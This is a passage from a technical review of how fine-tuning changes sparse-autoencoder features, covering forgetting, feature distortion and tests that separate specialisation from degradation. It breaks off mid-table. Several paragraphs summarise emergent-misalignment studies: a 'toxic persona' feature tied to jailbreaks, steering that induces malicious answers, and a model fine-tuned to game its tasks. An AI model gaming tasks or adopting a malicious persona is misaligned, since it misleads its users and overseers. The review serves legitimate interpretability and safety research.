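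Most pointer-like features were specific to one task, but a few recurred across several, and none was also value-like. The random words in the copying task have no topic, and the sequence may first appear outside the short window that a judge reads. Hoang and colleagues did not score the features for coherence, but features like these could score badly while performing the function the task requires.

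Describing a feature by its effect on the output sometimes helps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Such mismatches seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined features whose activating texts and effects both had reliable descriptions. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of these features.

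Pointer-like features can be hard to describe by either their inputs or their outputs. When Hoang and colleagues removed one in many different contexts, the model's predictions usually changed differently each time, as they would if the feature helped to copy whatever word the prompt contained. This variation would register as inconsistency in an output-based score.

None of this work compares a model before and after fine-tuning. It shows that useful features can look incoherent, but not that fine-tuning makes such features more common.

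### Ratings of the most influential features

If specialised features are useful but hard to describe, the features that most influence a model's output might have lower coherence ratings than the rest. Sarkar and Deka made a small comparison of these two groups in Gemma 2 2B, again without fine-tuning. They ran 200 passages of general text through the model and used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would change the predictions. A small language model then rated the 20 most influential features and 20 controls for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The influential features scored 0.15 points lower on average than the controls.

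Sarkar and Deka interpret the gap to mean that each influential feature is coherent by itself, but that the features serve different tasks and so form a mixed group. This wouldn't explain the gap if the judge rated one feature at a time, because the other features in the group wouldn't affect each rating.

Chance is a simpler explanation. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point (an assumption), the standard error of the difference would be

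√(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32

and the 95% interval would run from −0.77 to +0.47. Detecting a true gap of 0.15 reliably would take about 700 features in each group.

The ranking also doesn't identify the features that matter most for particular tasks. Sarkar and Deka checked the method on a smaller model, Pythia-70M, where earlier work had identified 56 features involved in subject-verb agreement. With prompts for that task, the top 5% of features included 55 of the 56. With general text, the method recovered only 4% of them. The gap of 0.15 is therefore very weak evidence about specialised features, even before considering its size.

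### Features that fine-tuning amplifies or repurposes

The specialisation explanation also assumes that fine-tuning mostly uses features the base model already has. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They used it to measure each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.

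Ten features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Amplifying the top one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that the model learned about such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them.

In pretraining text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features respond to the tone of a long passage, such as sarcasm, and the individual tokens that activate them have no obvious link to that tone. A judge with a 21-token window could miss the tone.

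After fine-tuning, the toxic persona feature was also more active on the test prompts, which included requests for quick ways to make money and for help with a hangover. A judge who saw such prompts alongside the villains' quotes would find the examples unrelated, because the connection is in how the model is about to answer. A lower coherence score is therefore likely, but Wang and colleagues did not compare scores before and after fine-tuning.

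Like a constant shift, amplification can lower a coherence score by raising weak overlaps above the SAE's threshold. If fine-tuning doubled each activation's component along the toy dictionary's cooking direction, the French contract's cooking score would rise from 0.16 to 0.32, enough to activate the feature. The feature's strongest examples would still be recipes, but its weak examples would include more unrelated texts.

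Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out changes due to the subject. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Amplifying a single feature in one of the well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

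However, most of the features with the largest changes in activity had no obvious connection to misbehaviour. Many detected particular tokens or the structure of a prompt, and a larger change didn't mean a stronger effect when Vetter and colleagues steered with the feature. An average coherence score for the most-changed features would therefore mostly describe features that don't explain the new behaviour.

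Fine-tuning can also give an existing direction a new use without amplifying it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons one line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before the text backtracked and subtracted the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

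Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but neither that direction nor the reasoning model's own made the base model backtrack. The reasoning model's later layers had apparently learned to use an existing signal in a new way. The direction was present across many contexts and didn't cleanly track backtracking, so a judge would probably have found it incoherent too. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model and think the direction is one of several that trigger backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, but the effect was much smaller.

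### Removing the features that changed most

If the changed features are specialised, removing them should harm the new skill. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked maths problems, which raised its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 74.7% to 81.3%. They applied the same SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 28,672 features by how much they had changed. The top 100 accounted for 25% of the total change. Maths accuracy fell quickly when they set the most-changed features to zero, but most of it remained when they removed random features.

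The random features may not be a fair control. Features that change a lot are probably also very active, while most randomly chosen features are active on few tokens, so removing them has less effect on any task. The control features should match the most-changed features in average activity. The removal test also measured only maths, so the most-changed features could have been important for everything the model does.

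Other results from Zhang and colleagues make a link to maths more likely. They added small layers that took selected features as input, and trained only those layers on the maths problems. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9% when they used 3,000 features that they expected to change, but fell to 74.0% with 3,000 random features. A language model also labelled about 90% of the features with the largest expected changes as maths features, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the only other choices were code and general dialogue.

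Naghashyar and colleagues tested for specificity more directly in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to answer questions about images. They selected features whose directions had rotated during this training and that were more active on questions about where things are. Removing any one of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on questions about the matching spatial relation, such as "above" or "left of", by 8 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy on general image questions fell by less than 1 point, and removing random features from the same layer had little effect.

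The 8-to-16-point range is probably somewhat inflated, because it covers only the top six features and each test used examples that activated the feature strongly. Still, some redirected features were easy to describe. One responded to which way an object was facing, and its examples fitted that description in both general and spatial questions. A redirected feature can evidently look as coherent as before, as long as the scoring includes text that it now responds to.

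### CLIP fine-tuned to reuse its features

Morelli and colleagues built specialisation into the training itself. They fine-tuned CLIP, the image model discussed earlier, with a penalty based on an SAE for the original model. Besides the usual loss for classifying images, the model had to minimise

λ₁ ‖Δx − W_dec Δz‖² + λ₂ (1/M) Σ |zⱼ^ft|

where Δx is the change in an image's activation, Δz is the change in its feature activities and M is the number of features. The first term penalises any change that the SAE's directions can't account for. The sum in the second covers only features that were inactive on that image in the original model, so it penalises new ones. Because this SAE always keeps a fixed number of features active, discouraging new features also protects the old ones.

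The results below include ordinary fine-tuning and the simpler penalty on any change in the activations. Feature entropy measures how evenly activity is spread over the features, so a lower value means that fewer features dominate. Fine-tuning used ImageNet. "Altered ImageNet" is the average over four harder variants of it, such as sketches, and "other collections" is the average over four other image sets.

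| | Features kept | Feature entropy | ImageNet | Altered ImageNet | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 2.63 | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19% | 2.67 | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| Penalty on any change | 67% | 2.60 | 82.8% | 64.5% | – |
| SAE-based penalty | 78% | 2.36 | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.63 corresponds to about 14 equally active features, and 2.36 to about 11. The model had concentrated on fewer features while keeping most of them. For example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, a different kind of sailing ship. After fine-tuning with the SAE-based penalty, the schooner feature remained active, but the pirate-ship feature became stronger than it, and the model got the answer right.

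This model meets both parts of the definition of specialisation, since it became better at its task and kept its accuracy on other images. But the penalty forced it to reuse old features. Ordinary fine-tuning did not keep most of them or lower the entropy, so the experiment shows only that specialisation is possible, not that it usually happens. It is also unclear whether the reweighting caused the better accuracy, because the simpler penalty did almost as well on ImageNet and its variants while hardly lowering the entropy.

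Morelli and colleagues did not score the features' coherence. Reweighting alone might not change coherence much, because the images that activate a feature most stay the same if its activity doubles on every image.

### Whether general information survived

A removal test shows that the model uses a feature, but it can't show that general information survived fine-tuning, which specialisation also requires. A model could depend heavily on its new maths features and still have lost much of its information about chemistry.

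The maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the fine-tuned Qwen model lost 9.8 percentage points in engineering, 6.4 in chemistry and 5.2 in physics. Law was almost unchanged and biology rose by 1.5 points. Accuracy on the test's own maths questions fell by 2.9 points, although it had risen on the other maths benchmark. So although the changed features mattered a lot for maths, the model had become worse at most other subjects. It may still have the information and only be worse at using it, but the lower accuracy means the removal test can't be treated as evidence of harmless specialisation.

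One answer to this objection is to measure general performance alongside the removal test. Naghashyar and colleagues found that removing a spatial feature hardly affected answers to general image questions, but this shows only that those answers don't depend on that feature. A better answer is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, as Morelli and colleagues did for CLIP.

Another reply is to test whether the model can still use features that fine-tuning weakened. In the misaligned models studied by Vetter and colleagues, amplifying the weakened safety features substantially reduced misbehaviour, so later layers could still respond to them. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment. The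 model could hardly have learned good behaviour from scratch from so few examples, so most of what it needed must have survived the earlier fine-tuning. These results concern behaviour, though, and knowledge of engineering or chemistry might not be as easy to recover.

Evidence suggests that some of the loss in engineering was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions, with the original model's answers, to the maths training data. Engineering results improved substantially when more of these questions were about engineering. When they weighted the mixture towards the subject they expected to suffer more, maths accuracy still reached 80.1%, only 1.2 points lower than with maths training alone.

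## How fine-tuning can damage general features

The extra questions that Zhang and colleagues mixed into their maths data probably helped because nothing else in that training penalised the model for getting worse at other subjects. A language model uses the same matrices to compute thousands of features, so a change that helps with maths problems also alters how the model processes a contract. During pretraining, a change that harmed performance on legal text would soon raise the loss, and training would correct it. A narrow fine-tuning dataset contains no legal text, so the same harm doesn't raise the loss and training doesn't correct it.

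As this account predicts, putting general data back into the loss prevents most of the damage. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting after standard LoRA training. Mixing in stand-ins for the original training data and penalising changes in the model's predictions cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the model learned the new task equally well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting if the loss covers past data and the model has spare capacity. It also notes that learning less with LoRA doesn't necessarily mean forgetting less.

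### Four kinds of damage

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting feature by feature. It represents each feature as a vector φ, whose direction and length show how a layer encodes the feature. Training can rotate or rescale this vector, which can cause four kinds of damage. The paper did not score coherence, so the last column is an inference from how the scores work.

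| Damage | What happens | Likely effect on coherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | The vector's length falls to zero | The feature drops out of the sample, and the average can move either way |
| Fading | The vector gets shorter | Weak examples fall below the threshold, so the score may hold or even rise at first |
| Merging | Two vectors rotate towards each other | The score falls, because texts about both concepts activate the same feature |
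| Lost readout | Later layers no longer pick up the feature correctly | None, if the dictionary is retrained on the fine-tuned model |

Only merging clearly predicts lower coherence. But a judge who labels the merged feature "legal or French text" could still do well on a detection test, although an intruder test would become harder.

To measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

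C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

In the toy dictionary, the legal and French directions are at right angles, so each has a capacity of 1 if we ignore the other features. If the French direction rotates until the cosine between them is 0.6, both capacities fall to 1/1.36 = 0.74. If the French direction then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41, while the legal direction's capacity rises to 0.92. If the two directions had stayed at right angles, the same shrinking would have left the French direction's capacity at 1.

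An SAE could still learn two features at a cosine of 0.6, but each would have false activations. If the French detector followed its direction, an English contract with a legal strength of 2 would give the French feature an activity of 1.0, more than the French contract originally gave it. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't undo such a loss of capacity. Later layers could in principle learn to read a feature that has only moved.

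Which features are at risk depends on what the new task activates. In a simplified model, Masip and colleagues show that features inactive on the new task receive no gradient, although they can still weaken if training uses weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights. Features that are active in both tasks but point to different answers are damaged most. General features such as negation or number are active in almost any text, so they are presumably more at risk than features for an unrelated niche subject.

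Masip and colleagues also trained a small image model on five tasks in turn and tracked its features with a crosscoder. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell, and the fading of features seemed to be the main cause. When they rebuilt the output layer to fit the features' new directions, accuracy recovered only for the first task. But they had picked the five most important features at the end of each task, when those features were near their peak, so some later decline was likely anyway. A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can also shorten directions by itself, as happened in Gemma. Masip and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

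### Feature distortion in a linear network

An older theory explains lost readout in particular. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, called the head. Their theory covers a network with two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v turns the features into a prediction v · Bx. For one training example with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

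∇_B = 2(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

Each update to B is therefore a multiple of v xᵀ. For an input u orthogonal to x, the features change by a multiple of v(x · u), which is zero. The same holds for any input orthogonal to all the training examples. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits the features that stayed the same.

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained layer, B = (1, 1), already computes this sum, and a new head multiplies it by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing finds v = 1, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning with very small steps changes both v and B₁, keeping v² − B₁² constant, and ends at v = 0.79 and B₁ = 1.27. The training inputs get correct answers because vB₁ = 1, but an input with only an x₂ part gets 0.79 times the correct answer because B₂ is still 1.

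If the head had started at 1, there would have been no error and no update. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first and full fine-tuning second. They tested all three methods on image collections, with six training sets and ten test sets from different sources:

| | Images like the training data | Images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
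| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten outside test sets. The two exceptions closely resembled the training images. Full fine-tuning also did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were worse, which is consistent with the theory.

The direct evidence for distortion is less clear-cut. On a collection of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%. In the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data don't move at all, but real images overlap too much for such a clean split.

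*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extended the theory to language models and LoRA. It found that the first step of the two-step method, linear probing, also reduces feature changes during fine-tuning by making the head's weights larger. However, chat models usually keep their pretrained output layer, so they lack the untrained head that caused the original effect. The theory fits better when developers replace that layer, as they did for the Gemma detector of machine-written text. Nobody tested whether distortion caused that detector's weakness on unfamiliar text.

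The theory also doesn't explain why general features would become incoherent. In the linear model, only the features of unfamiliar inputs stay the same during fine-tuning.

### Old facts hidden by a shared shift

Prompts to a language model share much of their wording and structure, so training on some of them moves the activations of others. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, model this with a memory in which each fact i has a key:

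k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is common to all facts, e_i is particular to one, and α determines how much the keys share. When the model learns new facts, the activation h of any old fact changes at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all old facts move together. If the new answers come from only part of the vocabulary, the shift favours those answers and the old ones lose out, although the old facts remain distinct from one another.

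Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as home town, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, then partly recovered even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly. Subtracting the average change in the prediction scores of A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

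They attribute the partial recovery to normalisation, the step in each layer that rescales activations to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once getting the new facts right depends on those differences, training reduces the shift.

Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, when they fine-tuned it on invented people. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never returned by themselves. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, but the result shows that a large drop in recall can occur mostly because the model fails to retrieve facts it still stores.

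A feature comparison might be badly misleading in this case. Like the constant shift after narrow fine-tuning, the shared shift could activate unrelated features in a frozen base dictionary and make them look incoherent, even though the facts are still in the model. The slow decline does harm individual facts, but it might be too small to show up in an average coherence score.

### Intruder dimensions after LoRA

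LoRA can also concentrate its changes in a few strong directions. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate terms:

W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition responds to the input direction v_i and adds the output direction u_i, scaled by the singular value σ_i. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares each of the strongest output directions after fine-tuning with all of the original ones. It calls a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. LoRA created many intruder dimensions in the language models LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa-base, while full fine-tuning created almost none.

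Models with more intruders forgot more. The rank correlation was 0.971 across training runs of RoBERTa and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. Longer training and higher learning rates increase both intruders and forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues got better evidence by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

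Intruders can't explain forgetting in general, though. In most of these comparisons full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA, despite having almost no intruders. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates, and also when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row and intruders from each task accumulated.

*VeFA* (2025) objects to this definition because fine-tuning can reorder singular directions, which lowers the cosine between directions in matching positions without erasing any knowledge. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare each new direction with all the old ones, so reordering alone can't create an intruder. Mixing old directions could, because an even mixture of five has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them. *VeFA* avoids this problem by comparing whole subspaces. But mixing probably isn't the main source of the intruders, because full fine-tuning should then have produced more of them.

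*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ. An intruder appears when the update in one direction is strong enough to stand out from the original matrix. An update of total length 10 has strength 10 if it lies in a single direction, but strength 1 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 100. LoRA confines its update to a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its update over many and stays below the threshold.

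The threshold varies greatly between models. Among the larger adapters that Xie and Alanwar tested, the share of layers with intruders was 0% for OLMo-2, 8% to 17% for Qwen and Llama, and 91% for Mistral. When they scaled 16 adapters up and down, the strength at which intruders appeared correlated closely with the strength at which the model began to predict ordinary text badly (a rank correlation of 0.86).

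An intruder is a direction in a weight matrix, not a feature. It adds its output whenever an input overlaps with its input direction, so it could plausibly interfere with features on unrelated text and make them less coherent. This is a guess, because Shuttleworth and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, not feature coherence.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model on answers from another source, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and reinforces those that earn a reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of runs under different settings. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new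 task, its scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task. To study this more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer.

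Suppose the original network gives an image of a 4 the probabilities 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for "9". Reinforcement learning might move these to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.43. Supervised training with "8" as the label might produce 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, a divergence of 2.74. Both networks would be right 99% of the time, but the second would have changed much more than necessary.

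In this small experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing images, compared with 71% for the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training to teach the network the correct labels closest to its original predictions, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original predictions and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

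The size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment, and the relationship differed between training methods. So large changes in features don't establish that the model has forgotten a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know the mechanism by which a larger KL divergence disrupts old knowledge.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they trace it to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model produces. Supervised training on the original model's correct answers still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

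Chen and colleagues also identify a case where the result reverses. In a simulation where the model could represent only one cluster of answers, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old answers under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. When the model had one cluster for old answers and another for new ones, it lost 0.12 under the supervised objective and almost nothing under the reinforcement objective. They think the second case is closer to a real language model.

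Fine-tuning can damage general features even when the training answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that supervised training also fits the style of the answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

KL divergence may be a less reliable guide elsewhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that it rose with forgetting on one dataset, but that the relationship was often negative on a biomedical one. Each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, which makes these results a reason for caution more than a refutation.

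### Contradictory answers from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can also make a model contradict itself more often. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 short questions, 20 times each. They chose questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't easily explain a contradiction. A judge model then grouped the 20 answers to each question into incompatible positions. The spread is the entropy of these positions, calculated like token entropy but from each position's share of the answers. It is 0 if all 20 answers agree, 0.20 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) if one answer dissents, and 0.69 nats if the answers split evenly between two positions.

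Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic varied little in the positions they took on each question, with an average entropy of 0.06 nats. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of one of these models, GPT-4.1, exceeded that average by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. The version trained on insecure code reached 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another version, trained on details of Hitler's life, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

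Most of these models kept their maths ability. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the word problems in GSM8K, and most fine-tuned versions scored between 93% and 95%. The two least consistent versions were the one trained to game its tasks, which lost 20 points, and the insecure-code one, which lost 16. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate inconsistency from lost ability in these two.

The models may have lost points without losing maths features. When Graham and colleagues added written reasoning to the insecure-code training answers, the resulting model scored 93%, and the same change raised the task-gaming model's score to 85%. Perhaps the original versions had mainly learned to answer without working through the problem. Adding reasoning also reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. Mixing an equal amount of harmless data into the politically slanted economics answers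 restored normal consistency in the models trained on them, although Graham and colleagues ran few such trials.

None of this measures features. A model could have separate, coherent features for a helpful assistant and a villain, and still contradict itself because sampling sometimes activates one and sometimes the other. A model with badly merged features could be completely consistent because it refuses every question. Inferring incoherent features from contradictory answers, or the reverse, therefore requires an experiment that links them.

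No experiment seems to have tested yet whether damage to a model's features makes it contradict itself. Graham and colleagues did no interpretability analysis, and outside researchers can't read GPT-4.1's activations. The closest work, on persona features, shows that a feature can control how often a model misbehaves, which is different from how often it contradicts itself. A direct test could fine-tune versions of an open model on narrow data mixed with different amounts of general data, then measure feature coherence and how much the answers vary in each version. If the two changed together, researchers could then change the affected features and see whether the contradictions changed too.

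## Tests that separate specialisation from degradation

All three explanations for a low coherence score predict a fall on general text, so a researcher needs tests on which their predictions differ:

| Test | Specialisation | Degradation | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence on general text | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Coherence on domain text | Holds or rises | Usually falls | Depends on the artefact |
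| Coherence with a larger or longer-trained dictionary | Little change | Little change | Recovers if the dictionary was at fault |
| Probes for general concepts | As accurate as before | Less accurate if the information has gone | As accurate as before |
| General benchmarks and loss on general text | About the same | Worse | About the same |
| Removing the features that changed | Harms the domain skill | No firm prediction | No more harm than removing similar features |
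| Training checkpoints | Domain skill rises while general loss stays flat | General loss rises during training | Score depends more on the dictionary than on the checkpoint |
| A little general training | Nothing to restore | Restores unused abilities quickly and erased ones slowly | Nothing to restore |

A model can lose an ability because the information that ability depends on is gone or because later layers no longer use that information. Both would look like degradation to users, but the ability is much easier to restore when the information is still there.

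### Two models and two kinds of text

The first test scores both models on both kinds of text. The researcher trains a dictionary on each model, with the same size, L0 and training text (half general and half domain, for example), and repeats this with several seeds. The scores below are invented. Models A and B are two possible results of fine-tuning the same base model:

| | Base model | Model A | Model B |
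|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Domain text | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On general text, both models score 0.08 lower than the base model. A study that used only general text would report the same result for both and couldn't tell them apart. The interaction, which is the change on domain text minus the change on general text, does differ:

Model A: (0.80 − 0.66) − (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.22

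Model B: (0.60 − 0.66) − (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.02

Model A's features have become more coherent on domain text and less coherent on general text, as expected from specialisation. Model B's features have become less coherent on almost all text. This is consistent with degradation, but it could also happen if the dictionary works less well on the fine-tuned model.

The subtraction cancels anything that affects both models equally on one kind of text. If the judge is less accurate on medical notes, for instance, both models' domain scores fall by the same amount and the interaction doesn't change. But the subtraction doesn't cancel the judge's errors on fine distinctions that only the fine-tuned model draws, so the interaction can understate specialisation.

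Training dictionaries with several seeds shows how much of the interaction could be noise. Suppose the researcher trains three per model, and the gap between domain and general scores has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds (also invented). The standard error of the interaction is then 0.02 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.016, and the 95% interval is about ±0.045. Model A's interaction is far outside that range, while Model B's can't be distinguished from zero.

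Even a clear interaction doesn't prove that general features survived. Model A's dictionary may also have used more of its limited space for domain text, where the fine-tuned activations vary more, so it described general text less well. If the general score recovers in a larger dictionary, limited space is the likely reason it fell.

Published comparisons rarely report all four cells, even for measures simpler than coherence. For example, Galichin and colleagues don't report FVU for the chat model on web text, so their results don't show whether the extra error they attribute to the chat model is specific to conversations.

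### Whether general information is still there

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a concept is present. It is often a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The researcher chooses concepts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is negated. Each model gets its own probes, trained on the same labelled texts, and the comparison uses new texts. Applying the base model's probes to the fine-tuned model as well shows whether a concept has moved:

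| | Base model's probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Concept unchanged | Works | Works |
| Concept moved | Fails | Works |
| Concept lost | Fails | Fails |

In the toy example, the base model's French probe would have w = (0, 0, 1). After French moves to (0.8, −0.6, 0), this probe gives the same answer for every text. A new probe can learn the new direction, and its output on the French contract is (2.0, 1.0, 0) · (0.8, −0.6, 0) = 1.0, the full original strength. A frozen SAE couldn't show whether the French feature had moved or been lost.

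Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, applied the same idea to SAE features. They trained a small image classifier on one group of classes, trained an SAE on its activations, and then trained the classifier on a second group. Ordinary training on the second group reduced accuracy on the first from 93% to 67% in one experiment, and many of the SAE's features stopped activating. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, many of the inactive features became active again, and classifiers trained before the second group was introduced regained most of their accuracy.

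For features that stayed silent, they tested whether a probe could predict the feature's old activity from the new activations. They found no feature completely lost, but they counted a feature as lost only if the probe's F1 score was exactly zero, and even guessing usually scores above zero. The spread of scores is more informative. Some features remained easy to predict, while others had become much harder. The average score kept falling as the model learned ten groups in a row with ordinary training.

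A probe's score also needs a better baseline than chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, in this case a class of images. Several methods reduced the model's accuracy on the class to zero, yet a probe could still recognise it. For one method, however, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was 46%, close to a probe's accuracy on a network retrained without the class. A probe can evidently recognise nearly half the images of a class that the network never learned, because the labelled examples teach the probe to combine other features.

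*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) similarly warns that a successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that meaningful knowledge remains, so it combines probes with two other kinds of evidence. For a language model, one possible baseline is a probe on a copy with random weights. Suppose that probe scores 85%, the base model's 95% and the fine-tuned model's 90% (invented numbers). The fine-tuned model has then lost half of the base model's 10-point lead over the random copy.

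Probing several layers is also useful. Järve and colleagues found that, as vision transformers trained, the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed, more often to an earlier layer than a later one. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, a probe at one layer could miss a concept that is easy to detect at another.

### Whether the model still uses it

A probe can succeed by finding any direction that predicts the concept, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose fine-tuning trains a model to answer everything in English. Its early layers may still detect French, so a probe for French would succeed even though the layers that produce the answer don't use that information.

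Removing the direction from the activations tests this. If r is the direction, with length one, the researcher replaces each activation x with

x − (r · x) r

and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting French text. If the loss rises in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model has probably stopped using that direction.

To test whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B relies on the features they had linked to refusal, Galichin and colleagues removed those features. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, then approximated it with 64 features from the base model's dictionary. They chose the features twice, once by activity in the chat model and once by activity in the base model, and only five were on both lists.

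| | Chosen in the chat model | Chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
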